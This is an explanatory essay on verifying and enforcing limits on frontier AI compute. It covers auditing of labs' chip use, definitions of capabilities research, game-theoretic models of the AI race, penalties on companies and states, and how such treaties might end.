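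In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the outside auditor two tasks, confirming that the company used its visible chips as it claimed and confirming that it used no others. Lifland argues that even rules that do not mention compute depend on the second task. For example, a company required to wait before using a new model for its own research could break that rule by running the model on chips the auditor did not know about.

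Cloud companies could provide an independent count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, so the owners of those chips should know how many each company has. A regulator could then compare the seller's figures with the buyer's, as with milk. The check works less well for Google, which owns its chips and divides them among its own AI research, its other products and outside customers. But the list of companies to check would be short, because five owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

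Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their scheme could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to manipulate it. Executives might lie, employees might mislead their own managers, and a company under pressure might gradually adopt convenient labels without anyone deciding to cheat. Larsen and Dean argue that with extra safeguards, auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure. They estimated that figure for a proposed system rather than measuring it in real audits, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail.

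If the 6 percent refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent. That would be two-fifths more than the proposed cap allows, but still far below the 64 percent in the example. An audit with that margin of error could miss a moderate violation, but it would expose a company that had hardly cut back.

Anthropic has taken a step towards this kind of disclosure, though the arrangement is voluntary for now. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

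### What counts as capabilities research

Even with a perfect log, someone would still have to decide which jobs the 15 percent cap should cover. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a workable definition. Limiting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the limit should still do so when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

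The simplest definition that would meet all three is to count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, so that companies can use the rest of their compute to do safety research and give the public access to their models. They accept that the boundary will be fuzzy. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research and ignore activities that use very little compute. If the boundary proved too hard to draw, they would consider ending the exemptions for narrow safety research, narrow product development or both.

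This caution can discourage safety work. Suppose a company uses 10 percent of its compute to make models follow instructions more reliably, which makes them both safer and more useful. If auditors count this as capabilities research, a 15 percent cap leaves the company only 5 percent for all other capabilities research, and it may well cut the safety work first. If they don't count it, the company has the full 15 percent for other capabilities research and also benefits from the exempt work. The choice of definition here triples the compute available for other capabilities research, a much larger effect than a 6 percent error in the audit.

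## Whether penalties could hold rival labs and states to a limit

A good audit would expose a company that ignored a 15 percent share cap, but someone would still have to make the company comply. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze how to detect violations but leave open what response would deter them.

AI is harder to police than oil in this respect. By the time OPEC's members retaliate, a member that cheated has already sold its extra barrels, but it keeps only the money. A lab that has trained a forbidden model keeps the model, what it learned from training it, and perhaps a lead over every rival that complied.

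### When the cheat keeps its lead

The retaliation condition, derived in the first section, is

d^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

Here C is a member's monthly profit while it complies, D is its monthly profit while it cheats undetected, and P is its monthly profit after the others retaliate. The number of months before detection is k, and d measures patience. If P equals C, the fraction is 1, and if P is higher, the fraction is more than 1. With C = 10, D = 15 and P = 12, for example, it is 5/3. In either case no member is patient enough to comply, because d is below 1.

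The longer a cheat goes undetected, the larger the lead it keeps. Suppose every rival retaliates by training without limit, and a cheat with no lead would then earn 7 a month. Each month of undetected cheating permanently adds 0.5 to that figure. After six months, the cheat would earn 10 a month even under retaliation, as much as it would have earned by complying.

The table gives the lowest d that sustains compliance in this invented example. The third column assumes that confiscating the model eliminates the lead, and the last column assumes that the cheat loses 6 a month when cut off from new chips.

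| Months before detection | Cheat keeps its model | Cheat loses its model | Cheat keeps its model but loses its chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 6 | none | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 12 | none | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Without another penalty, rivals have to detect the cheating within six months. Cutting off chips extends that to 18 months, after which the lead would be worth more than the lost chips. Confiscation works however late the cheating is detected, if the member is patient enough, but it is the hardest penalty to carry out because a company can copy a model in secret and its researchers will remember how they built it.

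Detection would have to be fast compared with a training run. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so an annual inspection would come far too late. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors could make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed, but that applies only to sites the inspectors know about.

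The second column also depends on the lead never fading. Suppose rivals detect the cheating after twelve months and eventually catch up, cutting the cheat's profit from 13 a month to 7. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, cheating pays only if the lead lasts about 50 months after detection.

### How long a lead might last

Some people expect that a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most mental work, would last indefinitely. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He therefore thought any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race.

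A better model may speed up the research that produces the next one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3, so a lab three months behind would be halfway when the leader finished.

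Anthropic's own figures offer some support for this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. In its October securities filing, the company put the share for September above 90 percent. But this share does not measure how much AI speeds up research. If writing code took up half of a project's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the project would go only twice as fast, and the remaining work might still have to wait for experiments to finish.

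Others expect rivals to catch up within months. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate that American models are about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies can learn from the outputs of American models, and Axios reports that models anyone can download are closing the gap. The 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. If a cheat's lead lasted only 7 months, a patient member in the example above would comply.

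However, a follower that stays 7 months behind only matches what the leader could do 7 months earlier. *America First*, a Substack article, says that only one country can produce a frontier model. And if progress accelerates as Gan assumes, the same 7-month lag could eventually mean a much larger gap in capability.

The two sides could therefore agree that a lead would last several months and still disagree about what the leader would gain. That depends on whether the leader could do something decisive in that time, such as disabling a rival's weapons or data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a country that broke out of it would need a lead of at least a certain length to win. Nobody knows how long a lead a country would need to win, and current evidence comes from models that are not powerful enough to test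 it.

### Models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, model two identical countries. Each chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm h. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of still getting there first. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other does if

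(0.5 − x)(A − B) > h.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. If h is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, compared with 60 if both keep to the normal pace. Both therefore accelerate and end up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating but both end up worse off if both cheat.

If h is 30, accelerating alone yields only 46, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But a country that expects the other to accelerate will do so too, because it will suffer the harm either way and accelerating improves its chance of winning.

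Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds that ends when someone reaches AGI. If one country accelerates, the other does the same from the next round on. Suppose that in the example with h = 10, each country earns 5 per round while both keep to the normal pace, 4 while both accelerate, and 7 while it accelerates alone.

In the model, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, complying is worth 105 and cheating 90. At 70 percent, complying is worth 62 and cheating 64. A round is effectively the time the other country takes to respond, so slow detection and fast AI progress weaken the agreement in the same way. The model assumes that both countries know the risks and agree about them, and that the danger doesn't increase if a second country also accelerates.

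*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between companies. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. As more firms enter the modeled race, each puts a larger share into speed.

Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. A catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so it may as well try to win. The model also implies that a cap on total compute could backfire where there are few firms. Extra resources may improve safety in that case, because developers can do more safety work alongside their other research (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026), and the cap would take some of those resources away. A share cap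 like Larsen and Dean's would not reduce resources for safety, because a company could move computing power there from capabilities research.

Harris also reports that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that competitors respond only to a limited extent. He models three labs that each use 50 percent of their compute for capabilities research, and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The table compares the results when one lab holds back with those under a rule for all three.

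| Who holds back | Research share of the lab or labs holding back | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 75% |
| One lab; the other two respond by slowing to 35% | 0.06% | 57% |
| All three, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between the rows matters more than the numbers. When Gan instead starts from a risk of 25 percent, a rule for all three labs reduces it to about 4 percent.

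### When fear of disaster replaces the temptation to cheat

The RAND model has two versions because the size of the shared harm determines whether a side gains by cheating on a rival that complies. If the harm is large enough, such cheating brings no gain, and assurance that the other side will comply matters more than the threat of punishment. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will help.

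*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates where the change happens. Let W be the gain from winning, L the loss from a disaster and q the chance that building the AI causes one. Building it while the other side holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qL, compared with zero if neither side builds it. Cheating therefore stops paying once

q > W/(W + L).

The threshold is 10 percent if a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 1 percent if it would be 99 times as bad.

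These ratios apply to someone who cares about humanity's survival, but a company's owners can lose only what they have invested. If winning would double a company's value and a disaster would wipe it out, W equals L and the threshold is 50 percent. A profit-maximising company may therefore want to cheat at a level of risk where its government would want to comply.

Some company leaders say they would rather have a mutual pause. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, and he answered "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, though they are what a company would say in a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

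Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each permanently stop developing. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop at a definite point. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop. Faster detection does not always help, because it reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

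In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances. Only racing is stable when risk is low, and only pacing is stable when risk is high. In between, either can persist. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is a reason to monitor the models companies use internally as well as those they sell.

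*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the race, and competitors deploy AI at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions, because a nation prefers a slim chance of surviving as the winner to certain doom as the follower. The disagreement seems to depend on whether holding back can persuade a rival to do the same. If the rival will race regardless, a country that stops still faces the danger and gives up its chance of winning. The paper also finds that verification slows the race early on but makes its last stage less stable.

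### Penalties on companies

To make cheating less attractive, penalties would have to either lower P or cancel the profit made before detection. The table lists the main options.

| Penalty | Who would apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator or court with power over the company | The company cannot pay more than it owns |
| Loss of its licence to run large clusters | National regulator | Also stops permitted work |
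| Liability for harm | Courts, when victims sue | Comes only after the harm |
| Loss of cloud access | Cloud companies, on a government's orders | Little effect on a company that owns its chips |
| Chip embargo | Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment | Leaves existing chips running |
| Trade or financial sanctions | Other states | Also hurt the states that impose them |
| Withdrawal from the limit | Other members | Restarts the race |

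Existing fines are far too small to enforce a compute cap. If a forbidden model were worth $10 billion to a company, and the company had a 50 percent chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. California's SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose AI developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover would pay at most €1.5 billion. Both laws punish companies for failing to meet duties such as reporting, and neither caps compute.

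Taking away a lab's computing power would be a stronger penalty, because the lab needs it to exploit its lead. The cloud companies that supply OpenAI and Anthropic could cut them off within hours. Google has its own data centres, so a government would have to send in inspectors or cut off the electricity.

Liability would do less to enforce the cap itself, because a company that broke the cap without hurting anyone would owe nothing. A company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and there might be nobody left to sue.

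Companies could also exclude any company that cheats from shared benefits. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for labs to share compute and data and charges them a fee to cover the added risk. In its model, labs stay honest because they would otherwise lose future deals. This works only while labs value those deals more than the lead they could gain by cheating.

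The latest American agreement contains none of these penalties. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed, so in his model each lab still gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord.

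### Penalties on states

A treaty's members would have to punish a state that let its companies exceed the cap or trained a forbidden model itself. Finke expects a breach to lead to sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. He thinks great powers would suffer only minor material harm and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A state might care less about its reputation if it expected advanced AI to make it less dependent on trade.

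A chip embargo would be a heavier penalty for a country that broke the limit, but it would work slowly. Gan's model assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a country whose growth in computing power stopped entirely under an embargo would have half as much as a previously equal rival after six months and a quarter as much after a year. That might be too late if the lead mattered within months.

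An embargo would also be much easier to use against China than against the United States. American companies design most of the leading chips, and the other main suppliers, including the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, depend on the United States for security. So China would have few ways to punish an American violation except by resuming its own training. A penalty on a state would also have to reach the company responsible, and the EU's milk levy failed to reach Italian farmers.

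Some proposals would give states more direct powers. Finke describes systems in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. China and the United States could then halt each other's training, but both would have to accept that a rival could shut down their data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals that rely on the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres. Such an attack could wipe out a rival's lead, which an embargo could not do, but it could also start a war.

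### How a limit ends

A member's willingness to comply also depends on how long it expects the limit to last. Finke surveyed major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set time limits or rules for leaving.

Arms treaties set different terms for leaving. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty allowed a member to leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. When North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, many members refused to recognise the withdrawal.

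An unclear end would be a particular problem for a compute cap. A government that came to believe AI was safe enough to continue would have no agreed way to get the cap raised, so it would have to persuade every other member, leave or cheat. The others would know this and might prepare to leave first. If the cap had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each month, d would fall to about 0.94. In the invented example, when detection takes a year, d must be at least 0.96 even if the authorities could confiscate the model.

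A fixed end date creates a different problem. Abraham and colleagues point out that in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both sides cheat from the start. Neither side can punish cheating in the last round, so neither has a reason to comply then, and the same logic applies to each earlier round in turn. Real governments may not reason so far ahead, but Finke expects developers to use the time before expiry to prepare for faster work.

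He recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which uses dates instead. Under that plan, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

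Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. He includes this clause mainly in case a country outside the treaty starts to catch up, and would otherwise leave it out. Notice would give the other members time to restart their own training, so a member that left openly would gain less of a lead than one that cheated in secret. By contrast, the UAE left OPEC three days after announcing its exit.

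Both supporters and opponents of the cap could try to manipulate the conditions for raising it. AI companies would have a financial interest in meeting them on paper, whether or not the danger had passed. Finke warns that if the treaty required a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident.
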